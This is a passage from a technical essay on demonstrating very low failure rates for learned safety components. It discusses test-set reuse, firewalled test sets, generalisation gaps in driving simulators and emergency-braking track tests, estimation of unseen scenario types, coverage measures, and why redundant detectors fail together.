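Fregonara and colleagues tested the effect directly by training 36,000 networks. In each run they trained 30 networks with different settings, then compared the one that did best on the test set with the one that did best on a separate validation set. Using the test set to choose a network inflated the scores on all five benchmarks, but other sources of chance, such as how they divided the data, affected the scores more. The rankings hardly changed when they used the test set to choose every network.

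One explanation for this resilience is that models tested on the same data tend to be similar. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found that ImageNet networks agree with one another far more than their accuracy alone would imply, so 20 similar networks amount to far fewer than 20 independent attempts. Another explanation, which Allouah and Duchi trace to Blum and Hardt, is that researchers mostly respond to clear improvements on the previous best result. By ignoring small differences, they also ignore much of the information that could leak from the test set.

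Neither explanation offers much reassurance to someone assessing a forklift. Benchmarks have preserved the ranking of models despite reuse, but a safety claim depends on the miss rate itself. If reuse made a detector's miss rate look half a percentage point lower than it is, the error would matter to few benchmark users, but it would be 50,000 times a limit of 10⁻⁷. Similarity between versions also helps less when developers retrain on each miss, because they are then changing how the detector handles the very cases it failed in the test.

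Catalogues of rare scenarios are often small, too. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives an example from the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest. By 2024 the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. A safety catalogue might contain only a handful of scenes with someone crouching behind a pallet, and a version of the component that handles those scenes may not handle others.

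Safety testers also usually give developers a result for each type of scenario, not just a single score. Allouah and Duchi prove that, in the worst case, the test set must grow exponentially with the number of separate criteria. They then attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of existing models and using the feedback to choose which to merge. When they learned only of new overall records, in 49 per cent of trials their entry came first on the reused test but not on held-back questions. This rose to 95 per cent when they also saw the results on each task for any entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task. These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect. An assessor still has good reason to distrust a scenario catalogue if developers have seen their results on each scenario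 for years.

### Keeping a test valid

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images, discourages companies from reusing test images. A company that reuses them anyway should keep them behind a "firewall", so that nobody involved in development sees them or learns more than summary results. It should also draw the test images at random from a growing database, limit how often it uses each one, and log each access with the person's name, the test conditions and the results.

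An assessor can check the firewall by finding out whether anyone who had permission to open the files also worked on the detector. The assessor also needs to check the log against the storage system's records, because developers are most likely to leave out failed runs. The FDA wants the company to record unreported results as well, and the assessor needs those results to decide whether to allow for one attempt or 20. Testers can confirm that the tested version is the released one by comparing checksums of the weights, which are short codes that change if any weight does.

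The FDA also asks for separate results on reused and new images. If a detector misses 1 per cent of people in the reused recordings and 4 per cent in the new ones, its developers have probably tuned it to the reused ones. This check works at today's miss rates but not at SIL 3, where an acceptable detector should miss nobody in either group.

Randomised parameters make it harder to tune a product to the test points. Neurohr and colleagues warn that any catalogue of fixed values leaves gaps, and that small changes in the input can make a learned component fail, so it may fail between two neighbouring values at which it succeeded. If a detector fails in a band covering 1 per cent of the forklift's speed range, and none of the fixed test speeds falls inside that band, those tests will never reveal the fault. Testing at 300 randomly drawn speeds gives a 95 per cent chance of finding it. The assessor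 should draw the values after the developers have handed over the weights.

Euro NCAP took a step in this direction in 2026, when it extended the test with the braking car to 11 pairs of speeds and seven impact locations. For some kinds of variation, manufacturers predict how their cars will perform, and Euro NCAP checks the predictions with randomly selected tests. According to Smy's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing*, Euro NCAP's secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, expects more flexible testing to stop manufacturers from engineering cars to a narrow set of targets. But the ranges are still public. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) sets out the conditions laboratories must follow, and about 80 per cent of the score for frontal and lane-departure collisions comes from the standard range. Manufacturers can therefore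 still tune to the ranges, but that takes a more capable system than tuning to four points.

Testers cannot detect whether a component has been fitted to a simulator's regularities by randomizing the scenario parameters, because every random scenario contains those regularities. They need real encounters that the developers have never used, such as ones staged at a new site.

The safest option is a new test for each release. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and giving developers the used one after each round. A new test makes it harder to compare releases, because the score can change with the scenarios as well as the detector. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects for medical software. Running the old and new versions on the new test shows how much the detector has improved, and running the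 new version on the old test shows whether it has lost any earlier abilities.

Testers can make a stock of sealed recordings last longer by playing them in random order and stopping at the first miss. They then give the developers every recording played so far and test the next version on unused ones. A version that misses one person in 10 million gets through about 10 million encounters on average, so bad versions use up relatively few recordings. The version that finally passes still needs 600 million unused encounters if the assessor has allowed for 20 attempts at SIL 3. A fleet of 1,000 forklifts, each working 2,000 hours a year, would take 30 years to record them.

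## Measuring the drop in performance outside tested scenarios

Sealed recordings keep a test valid, but if they come from the same fleet as the developers' recordings, they show the same warehouses, lamps and work clothes. A detector that passes may still do worse at a site with skylights or among people in fire protection suits. A component's **generalisation gap** is the difference between its performance on familiar data or scenarios and on new ones. Researchers have measured it with new images, altered simulations and cars on test tracks.

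### New tests built to match old ones

The simplest method is to repeat an old test with new examples. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures for collecting images as closely as possible. Accuracy fell on the new images, but the ranking of networks held.

The newest networks lost less accuracy than older ones, even though their developers had had the most opportunity to tune them to the old images. If years of such tuning had caused the fall, the newest networks should have lost the most. Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old images also brought more than one point on the new ones. Reuse had only a limited effect in Fregonara and colleagues' later experiments as well.

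That points to slight differences between the old and new images, which is hardly more reassuring for a safety assessor. If accuracy falls when researchers try to keep everything the same, it may well fall further when a forklift moves to another warehouse with a different floor, shelving and lamps.

A matched test shows how a component performs on new examples from almost the same source, but it cannot detect a very small gap. Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of people in an old test of 10,000 and the developers run a new test of the same size. Chance alone makes the two results differ by about 0.14 percentage points, so the developers could distinguish only a gap of around 0.3 points or more from chance. That gap is 300,000 times the forklift detector's SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁸ per demand. A matched test also has the same mix of situations as the old one, so a situation that makes up one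 encounter in a million will probably be missing from both.

### Matched pairs of routes

If testers change the road, traffic and weather when they put a component in a new situation, they cannot tell which change caused a failure. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) isolates the cause by using pairs of routes with the same location, road layout and traffic in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One route contains a standard CARLA scenario, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, and the other changes a single feature, for example by replacing the pedestrian with an animal.

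The benchmark has 100 such pairs, and its new routes cover 17 new classes of scenario. The routes are short, averaging 219 metres, so that each failure can be traced to one scenario. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned driving models three times each, along with a rule-based program for comparison. The table gives the share of routes that each system completed successfully.

| Driving model | Familiar routes | New routes | Relative fall |
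|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rule-based) | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The learned models' success rates fell by an average of 15 percentage points, or 22.8 per cent in relative terms. The models that did best on familiar routes did not have the smallest falls, and PlanT 2.0, which had the highest success rate of the seven on those routes, fell the most.

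Gerstenecker and colleagues then looked more closely at the four leading models: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. For this they used a combined score, the harmonic mean of the success rate and a driving score that takes off points for collisions and traffic offences. The fall depended heavily on what had changed:

| What the new route requires | Average fall in combined score |
|---|---|
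| A new behaviour, such as waiting at a fully blocked road | 53.6% |
| Steering around an unfamiliar obstacle or layout | 33.6% |
| Slowing or stopping for something that looks unfamiliar | 7.2% |
| Ignoring something irrelevant, such as a crowd on the pavement | smallest of the four |

The worst result came from a large wall across the road. In four of the five cases, the wall showed a full-size picture of a road. All four models fell from a combined score of around 100 to zero. Some treated the picture as a continuation of the road, and SimLingo correctly identified a vehicle in it. But a score of zero means they also failed at the fifth wall, so the picture cannot be the whole explanation. TransFuser++ also has lidar, whose distance readings a picture cannot change, and it still failed to react.

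Other results suggest that the models had learned cues specific to CARLA's scenarios rather than what an obstacle is. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at a construction site with traffic cones and a large warning sign, but zero when the cones were removed. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to zero when the sign was removed. When a small group of people walked along the lane, SimLingo collided in 87 per cent of cases. It often described a car or cyclist that did not exist and slowed down for it. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ recognised deer and zebras, which have visible, human-like legs, more reliably than pigs and crocodiles.

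PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator rather than using cameras. Its failures therefore come from how it learned to respond to objects, and a person detector with perfect recall would not have prevented them.

The rule-based program's small drop in performance is weaker evidence for hand-written rules than it looks, because the program also receives exact information from the simulator and was extended to handle the new scenarios. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended it so they could check that each route can be completed, and its result shows that the routes are solvable. How a rule-based program would perform in scenarios its programmers had never seen remains unknown.

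The forklift's task of stopping for a person is closest to the third row of the table, where the models lost only 7.2 per cent. But none of these percentages is a failure rate for actual use, because the researchers chose the scenarios for their novelty and nobody knows how often such situations occur. TransFuser++, the best learned model on the new routes, failed on 38.9 per cent of them. If one demand in a million were like these routes, such demands alone would produce a failure rate of about 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ per demand, 39 times the limit of 10⁻⁸.

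### Limits of simulation

The seven models are research systems, and the simulator offers little variety to learn from. The gap might be smaller for a company that trains on millions of miles of real driving, or it might be larger, because real roads change in many ways at once, while the two routes in each *Fail2Drive* pair differ in only one way.

Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer to real roads. They argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for real-world robustness. It is doubtful that it is even necessary for models trained outside CARLA. A network trained on images of real people might miss CARLA's simulated people because they look artificial, and still work well in a warehouse.

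Simulated weather may not show how much a detector's performance would drop in real weather. In *Safety2Drive*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) added snow, rain, fog, sensor noise and other disturbances to CARLA scenes. In a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the camera-based detector YOLOv5 scored 0.883 out of 1 in clear conditions, 0.306 in rain and 0.072 in snow. The lidar-based detector PointPillars scored 0.621 in clear conditions, 0.623 in rain and 0.621 in snow. Real rain and snow scatter laser light, so PointPillars' steady scores may result from how the simulator represents weather. The same limitation could exaggerate YOLOv5's drop. Settling either question would require recordings from real snow.

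### Track tests of emergency braking

Tests on a track avoid this problem because they use real cars, sensors and light. Automatic emergency braking suits these tests because independent organisations already rate it under fixed protocols and can then change one condition. In the standard pedestrian test of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports tests in which researchers changed the clothes and the street lighting.

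They drove three 2023 model-year cars at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. The table shows how much each car slowed on average with low beams, where 100 per cent is a complete stop.

| Car | Added light | Black clothing | White clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
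| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84 per cent of runs and the Mazda in 88 per cent, while the Subaru hit it once. Under the standard night-time protocol, IIHS had rated the Subaru "superior", the top rating, and the Honda "advanced", but had not rated the Mazda. Those ratings did not indicate that the Honda would fail to slow at all for someone in a reflective jacket.

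The results are also irregular. More light helped the Honda detect a dummy in white up to 10 lux, but the Honda did worse at 20 lux. The reflective jacket helped the Mazda in the dark but hindered it at 20 lux. An engineer could not have predicted the Mazda's response to the jacket under good lighting from tests of the jacket in the dark and of black clothing under good lighting.

Performance was worst with reflective strips on the arms and legs, which make a walking person easy for human drivers to recognise. With the strips, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed in any lighting. Road workers wear a similar pattern, usually on orange or yellow clothing. IIHS does not know why the two systems performed poorly, and a track test of a finished car cannot show whether the camera, the network or the braking logic was at fault.

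Newer cars avoid pedestrians more often in the dark but still have trouble with reflective clothing. The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four sedans from 2024 and 2025, also at 25 mph, as ConsumerAffairs reports in *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds*. The cars avoided the dummy in 60 per cent of night-time runs, compared with none in AAA's 2019 tests (AAA, 2025). When the dummy wore high-visibility clothing of the strictest American class, the cars avoided it 95 per cent of the time by day. At night, the effect of the clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

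In October 2026 the German motoring club ADAC published night tests of six current cars. WinFuture's *ADAC schlägt Alarm* (2026) lists the Tesla Model Y, Mercedes CLA, BYD Seal, Opel Astra, Hyundai Tucson and Dacia Duster. Hesse's *ADAC-Studie* (2026) reports that all six recognised an adult in an ordinary safety vest in time and avoided a collision. But when people wore more strongly reflective clothing, the cars often failed to recognise them in time, and children were at particular risk. Tests with the ordinary vest alone would have suggested that reflective clothing was no longer a problem.

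Testers can also extend the range of speeds. In AAA's 2024 tests, three out of four vehicles avoided a collision with a car ahead at 45 mph but none did at 55 mph, according to AutoConnectedCar's *automatic emergency braking is improving but not at high speeds yet* (2024). This drop is harder to attribute to learning because braking from 55 mph takes about 1.5 times the distance it takes from 45 mph, so the sensors' range may have been too short.

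None of these systems replaces the driver or was designed to meet SIL 3. They are still useful evidence about the gap, because they are finished products that have had far more development than a research model. But a track test covers only a handful of cars and a few conditions already suspected of causing problems, so it gives no failure rate for ordinary driving. IIHS has also compared crash records and found that pedestrian emergency braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but makes a negligible difference on dark roads.

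### Estimating the chance of an unseen type

Testers can only stage situations that someone has thought of, such as a dummy wearing reflective strips. But they can estimate how often situations nobody has thought of will turn up, using a method called **Good–Turing estimation**. According to *STADS* (2018), Alan Turing developed it while breaking the Enigma codes during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good later published it.

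Suppose a fleet of forklifts logs n encounters and someone sorts them into types, such as "crouching, dark jacket, dim light". The probability that the next encounter belongs to a type not yet in the log is approximately

unseen share ≈ f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once in the log.

This is because, if the next encounter were added to the log and all the entries were shuffled, any entry would be equally likely to have been the last to arrive. The last to arrive was a new type only if that type appears nowhere else in the log, so the chance that it was new is the share of entries whose type appears once. One extra entry barely changes that share in a long log, so testers can estimate the chance before the next encounter happens.

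Using each type's observed frequency as its probability would not work. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out that this leaves no probability for types that have not been observed.

Take a log of one million encounters in which 40 types appear exactly once. The estimated unseen share is

40 / 1,000,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁵,

so about one encounter in 25,000 will be of a new type. At ten encounters an hour, a single forklift would meet one every 2,500 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 would meet one every two and a half hours of operation.

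If the detector missed everyone in these new situations, its failure rate would be 4,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁸ per demand, even if it never missed anyone else. To stay within the limit, it could miss at most one person in 4,000 in situations that no test had included. Detectors in published tests miss far more than that, even with familiar kinds of images.

A longer log would reduce the estimate only slowly. If 40 types still appeared only once, the log would need 4 billion encounters to bring the unseen share down to 10⁻⁸. A fleet of 1,000 forklifts, each working 2,000 hours a year, would take 200 years to record that many.

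The estimate also has a margin of error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its mean squared error after n encounters is about 0.61/n in the worst case. With a million encounters, the typical error could be as large as 8 × 10⁻⁴, or 20 times the estimate itself. Because so few types appeared only once, the error is probably nearer 10⁻⁵, which is still 1,000 times the limit.

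An assessor can avoid this uncertainty by fixing the list of types and then logging new encounters. If 300 million pass without a new type, the zero-failure rule puts the unseen share below 10⁻⁸ at 95 per cent confidence. This takes as many encounters as testing the detector itself, about 15 years for the same fleet, but the result remains valid when the developers retrain the detector because it describes the warehouses rather than the software.

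#### What counts as a type

The estimated unseen share depends on how finely someone divides the encounters into types. If the only type is "person", it has appeared more than once by the second encounter, so the estimate is zero. If every image counts as its own type, each type appears exactly once and the estimate is 100 per cent.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show how quickly the answer changes between these extremes. They extend the idea from types never seen to types with too few examples, and apply it to wearable motion sensors. One dataset had 14 types when they distinguished only the activities, 44 when they also distinguished the sensor's tilt, and 78 when they added the intensity of movement. With a still finer division, types with fewer than five examples accounted for about 95 per cent of the probability.

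They found the same 95 per cent in the records of 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and take the agreement as evidence that the method reveals a general problem. A simpler explanation is that 275 admissions are too few to provide five examples of most diagnoses. The percentage depends on the sample size and how the records are divided into categories, so it does not measure the danger by itself.

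For a safety claim, two encounters belong in the same type only if the detector responds to both in the same way, and nobody knows in advance which encounters those are. For example, the Mazda slowed by 53 per cent for an adult in a reflective jacket at night but did not slow at all for one wearing reflective strips, so "adult in reflective clothing at night" cannot be treated as a single type.

This also limits how *STADS* applies the method to fuzzing, in which a program feeds generated inputs to another program to make it fail. When no input has exposed an error so far, *STADS* uses the estimated unseen share as an upper limit on the remaining risk of an error. This works if every error belongs to a type of its own, which would have counted as new when it appeared. A learned component can detect one crouching person and miss the next, so it can still fail on types that testers have already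 seen.

Finally, the formula requires independent encounters. If someone wears an unusual jacket for a whole shift, the forklift may log it 80 times. The jacket then doesn't count as a type seen once, and the estimate comes out too low. Counting each type once per shift corrects this. If 100 types each turned up in only one of 12,500 shifts, testers should expect a new type about every 125 shifts. A fleet of 1,000 forklifts working one shift a day would meet about eight new types a day. A log from the old sites provides no basis for estimating what is unseen at a new site.

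### Scenario coverage

Car manufacturers more often report how much of a planned range of conditions their tests cover. The range comes from the **operational design domain** (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system may operate, such as dry roads below 60 km/h in daylight. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways of calculating this coverage.

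Some coverage measures track whether new data still add anything, for example by counting the different sequences of manoeuvres in the recordings. They have no natural maximum, so it is hard to decide when to stop collecting data. Other measures fit a curve to the growth of the covered range and estimate where it will level off. These would reach 100 per cent only with infinite data. The most convenient measures start from a list, such as every type of road and weather in the ODD, and give the share of items that the tests include.

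Coverage of a list can reach 100 per cent only because somebody decided beforehand what to put on it. If nobody lists reflective strips, a test programme can reach full coverage without them. Good–Turing estimation at least uses the data to indicate that something is missing.

Coverage can also be high when few combinations of parameters have been tested. One measure that de Gelder and colleagues describe considers each continuous parameter, such as speed or distance, separately. Suppose a scenario has ten parameters and testers divide each into ten ranges. Ten well-chosen tests can include every range of every parameter, which gives 100 per cent coverage but includes only ten of the ten billion possible combinations.

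The Subaru's results show how this can hide a failure. A tester could include all four outfits and all three light levels in four tests: black clothing at 10 lux, white clothing at 20 lux, and the jacket and the strips each with no added light. The Subaru stopped completely in all four. It hit the dummy only with the strips at 10 lux, which those four tests leave out.

Testing every combination would still leave the gaps between tested values that Neurohr and colleagues warn about. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, propose including the resulting uncertainty in the criteria for accepting a car. Narrower ranges shrink the gaps but require more tests. Increasing the number of ranges for each of the ten parameters from 10 to 20 multiplies the number of combinations by about 1,000.

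Coverage can also weight conditions by how often they occur, so that a common speed counts for more than a rare one. This brings it closer to a failure rate, but also shows how far ordinary coverage figures are from the strictest limits. To leave less than 10⁻⁸ of demands uncovered, tests would have to cover more than 99.999999 per cent of them. One method in the review treats the central 99 per cent of parameter values as "reasonably foreseeable", which leaves out 1 per cent, or a million times 10⁻⁸.

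The frequencies are uncertain. De Gelder and colleagues mention estimates from a dataset with 6,000 km of driving. By the zero-failure rule, a situation that never appears in 6,000 km could still occur once every 2,000 km. Researchers also often assume that parameters vary independently, because estimating their joint frequencies takes far more data. Suppose 10 per cent of encounters in a warehouse happen in dim light and 10 per cent involve reflective strips. The two would coincide in 1 per cent of encounters if they were independent, but in 10 per cent if only the night shift, which works in dim light, wears strips.

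Some measures instead use activity inside the component. **Neuron coverage** is the share of a network's units that became active at least once during testing. It resembles the share of a program's lines that a test has executed, but a reviewer can check the purpose of a line of code. A unit may become active both when the network detects a person and when it misses one, so activating every unit does not show that the outputs were right.

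Low coverage points to conditions that testers have neglected, but high coverage is much harder to interpret. De Gelder and colleagues list validating scenario measures among the subjects that need more research. Until someone establishes how coverage relates to failures in use, a manufacturer that has covered 95 per cent of its ODD has no basis for claiming a lower failure rate than one that has covered 80 per cent.

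## Combining several imperfect detectors

No practical test can show that a single detector misses fewer than one person in 200 million. Engineers who need such a low figure often build the system from several weaker parts. Suppose three detectors watch the same warehouse aisle, and the forklift stops when any of them reports a person, so it fails to stop only if all three miss. If each misses one person in 585 and their misses are independent, all three miss the same person about once in 200 million (585³) encounters.

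This is the strongest argument that learned components can meet SIL 3, because it also makes the testing manageable. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive how many samples each of n independent detectors must get through without a miss:

N = −ln(α / n) / p^(1/n).

Here p is the tolerable miss rate of the whole system and α is the accepted chance of passing by luck. For three detectors, a target of one miss in 200 million encounters and 95 per cent confidence, N is about 2,400 encounters per detector. A fleet of 1,000 forklifts meets that many people in a quarter of an hour. Testing the three detectors as one system would take 600 million encounters.

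### The freight-train study

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies this argument to freight trains that run on open track at up to 120 km/h with nobody on board. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is on it. The paper sets the tolerable hazard rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the SIL 3 limit, because a freight train endangers fewer people in a collision than a passenger train.

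Their basic unit is a module with two channels. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, though two differently trained networks are also allowed. Each channel has its own camera, processor board and power supply. A voter combines the two outputs and favours stopping, so the module reports an obstacle if either channel does. If the channels disagree for long, the voter also reports a fault.

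Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles. If the misses are independent, a module misses

0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016,

or one obstacle in 625. They assume that an obstacle or badly degraded images occur twice a day, so a single module fails dangerously at a rate of

2/24 × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ here, which does not follow from its inputs. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), a later report, gives the correct figure. The error does not affect the final result, and a single module does not meet even SIL 1 with either figure.

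The complete system has three modules and a second voter, which brakes the train unless all three agree that the track is clear. Its rate is

2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

about 290 times lower than the limit. Two modules would give 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, roughly twice the limit.

The result is cautious in one respect, because the study treats each obstacle as a single request and ignores the many images a train records as it approaches. It also hardly depends on the assumed accuracy. If each of the six channels missed one obstacle in ten, the rate would be 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ and the system would still pass.

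However, the final figure is too low to claim because it lies below the SIL 4 band. Peleska and colleagues also assume a voter built to SIL 4 and acknowledge that adding modules does not make the voter more reliable. A voter that only just meets SIL 4 may fail 10⁻⁸ times an hour, which is 29 times the rate calculated for the whole system. Even with such a voter, the system's total failure rate would stay well below the SIL 3 limit, so the voter is not the main weakness.

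### Testing for missed classes and for independence

The study proposes one statistical test for each channel's miss rate and another for independence. The first uses the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone must buy to collect every card in a series. Here the cards are classes of obstacle images. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network's output changing on the way. Testers draw random images from a large database until every known class has turned up. If class i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of draws is

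E(X) = ∫ [1 − Π(1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx, integrated from 0 to infinity.

For ten equally common classes, this comes to about 29 draws. Testers then suppose they have overlooked a class of obstacles that the network misses, add it to the formula, and calculate how many draws would very probably reveal it. If it does not turn up within that many draws, they conclude that the list was complete.

These classes are better defined than a list of situations written by people, because they come from the network's own behaviour. But once the overlooked class is much rarer than the others, it alone determines the number of draws, and the zero-failure rule applies again. Ruling out a class that makes up one obstacle in a million takes 3 million draws. The test is therefore practical for a channel that may miss 4 per cent of obstacles, but not for the whole system. Peleska and colleagues tried their method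 of finding classes on handwritten digits because no public database of railway obstacles existed at the time.

For the independence test, an algorithm identifies the pixels each channel needed to reach its result on an image. A chi-square test, which compares how often two things coincide with how often they would by chance, then checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are related, developers retrain or redesign the network. Otherwise, Gleirscher and colleagues multiply the two miss rates.

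This test does not justify multiplying the channels' miss probabilities, because it examines which pixels the channels use, not whether their misses are independent. Two channels could rely on different parts of a fallen tree and both miss it at dusk. Two good channels should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so a good pair would probably fail the test. A pair that passes may also have some dependence too weak for the test to detect.

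### How few shared failures the design can tolerate

A very weak dependence is enough to break the argument. Suppose that a share β of each module's failures are common-cause failures, in which all three modules miss the same obstacle. The system's rate is then at least

2/24 × 0.0016 × β ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ × β per hour.

This exceeds 10⁻⁷ once β is more than about 0.075 per cent, or one module failure in 1,300.

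| Module failures shared by all three | Dangerous failures per hour | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | far below the SIL 3 limit |
| 0.075% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | at the SIL 3 limit |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| 10% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | none |
| All | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | none, same as one module |

The whole system may miss at most one obstacle in 833,000. By the zero-failure rule, showing this directly would take 2.5 million obstacles without all the detectors missing the same one. If each train encountered two obstacles a day, 1,000 trains would need 3.4 years to reach that number.

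Measuring the dependence instead does not save testing. Gottschalk and colleagues show that, for two detectors, demonstrating a low enough correlation takes about as many samples as testing the combined system, even if the true correlation is zero. Butler and Finelli similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at such low failure rates, experiments cannot justify assuming that conventional programs fail independently. Redundancy therefore reduces testing only if assessors have some other reason to believe the detectors fail independently.

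### Why separate developers make the same mistakes

One possible reason to expect independent failures is that different people built the channels without talking to each other. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether this is enough. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. The versions were extremely reliable individually, as Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, but several failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

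*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs mishandled the same two conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Changing the agent or the language did not prevent this.

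Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from groups of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. The worst trio failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. But voting cannot remove a mistake that two of the three programs share, because those two outvote the third.

A theory from the 1980s explains why independence fails even when developers never communicate. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee suggested that inputs differ in difficulty, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen version gets them wrong. If p is the average difficulty, two versions both fail with probability

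P(both fail) = p² + variance of the difficulty.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise the probability that the versions fail together is greater than p², even if they fail independently on each input.

The freight train shows how much this matters. Suppose one obstacle in 1,000 is hard to see, such as a grey branch at dusk, and each of the six channels has an even chance of missing it. For all other obstacles the miss rate is 3.95 per cent, so the average is still 4 per cent. All six channels miss a hard obstacle with a probability of 0.5⁶, or one in 64. That alone gives

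2/24 × 0.001 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

which is 13 times the limit. Tests of a single module would hardly reveal the problem. In 10,000 obstacles they would show about 18 joint misses instead of 16, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extends the theory to versions built by different methods. The probability that both versions fail then depends on whether the same inputs are difficult for both methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, joint failures can even be rarer than under independence. This supports the decision to pair a neural network with conventional image processing, but it does not show that the two fail independently, since a dark branch against dark ballast is hard for both. Nor can the theory be used to calculate the probability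 that both fail. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* describes the original model as essentially conceptual, because the variance is so difficult to estimate.

### Measured correlation between neural networks

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly the errors of neural networks are correlated. A correlation ρ of 0 means the errors of two networks are unrelated, and 1 means that both always fail on the same inputs. For two networks with the same small error rate p, the probability of a joint error is approximately

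P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p².

If two detectors each have a miss rate of 4 per cent and their misses have a correlation of 0.25, their joint miss rate is 1.2 per cent, seven times the 0.16 per cent that the freight-train study assumes for a module. Correlation matters even more for better detectors. Two detectors that each miss one person in 14,000 would together meet the target of one in 200 million if their misses were independent, but a correlation of only 0.01 would make their joint miss rate 140 times the target.

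The measured correlations were far higher than 0.01. Two networks trained on the same images of handwritten letters had a correlation of 0.71. When their training images, designs and starting weights all differed, the correlation fell to 0.58. On small colour photographs, the corresponding figures were 0.73 and 0.65. Most of the drop came from using different training images, and changing the design had almost no effect.

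In another experiment, five separately trained networks each read about 91 per cent of letters correctly. If their errors had been independent, all five would have misread the same letter about six times in a million. They all misread about 4 per cent of the letters. Some handwritten letters are ambiguous even to people, which may explain part of this, but unclear shapes on a railway track present the same difficulty.

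Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make different errors. This reduced the average correlation among five networks to 0.43, but the accuracy of one of them fell to 39 per cent. Showing each network the same digit from a different angle worked better, with a correlation of about 0.24. Even then, all five were wrong together on about 3 per cent of digits, compared with the 0.09 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

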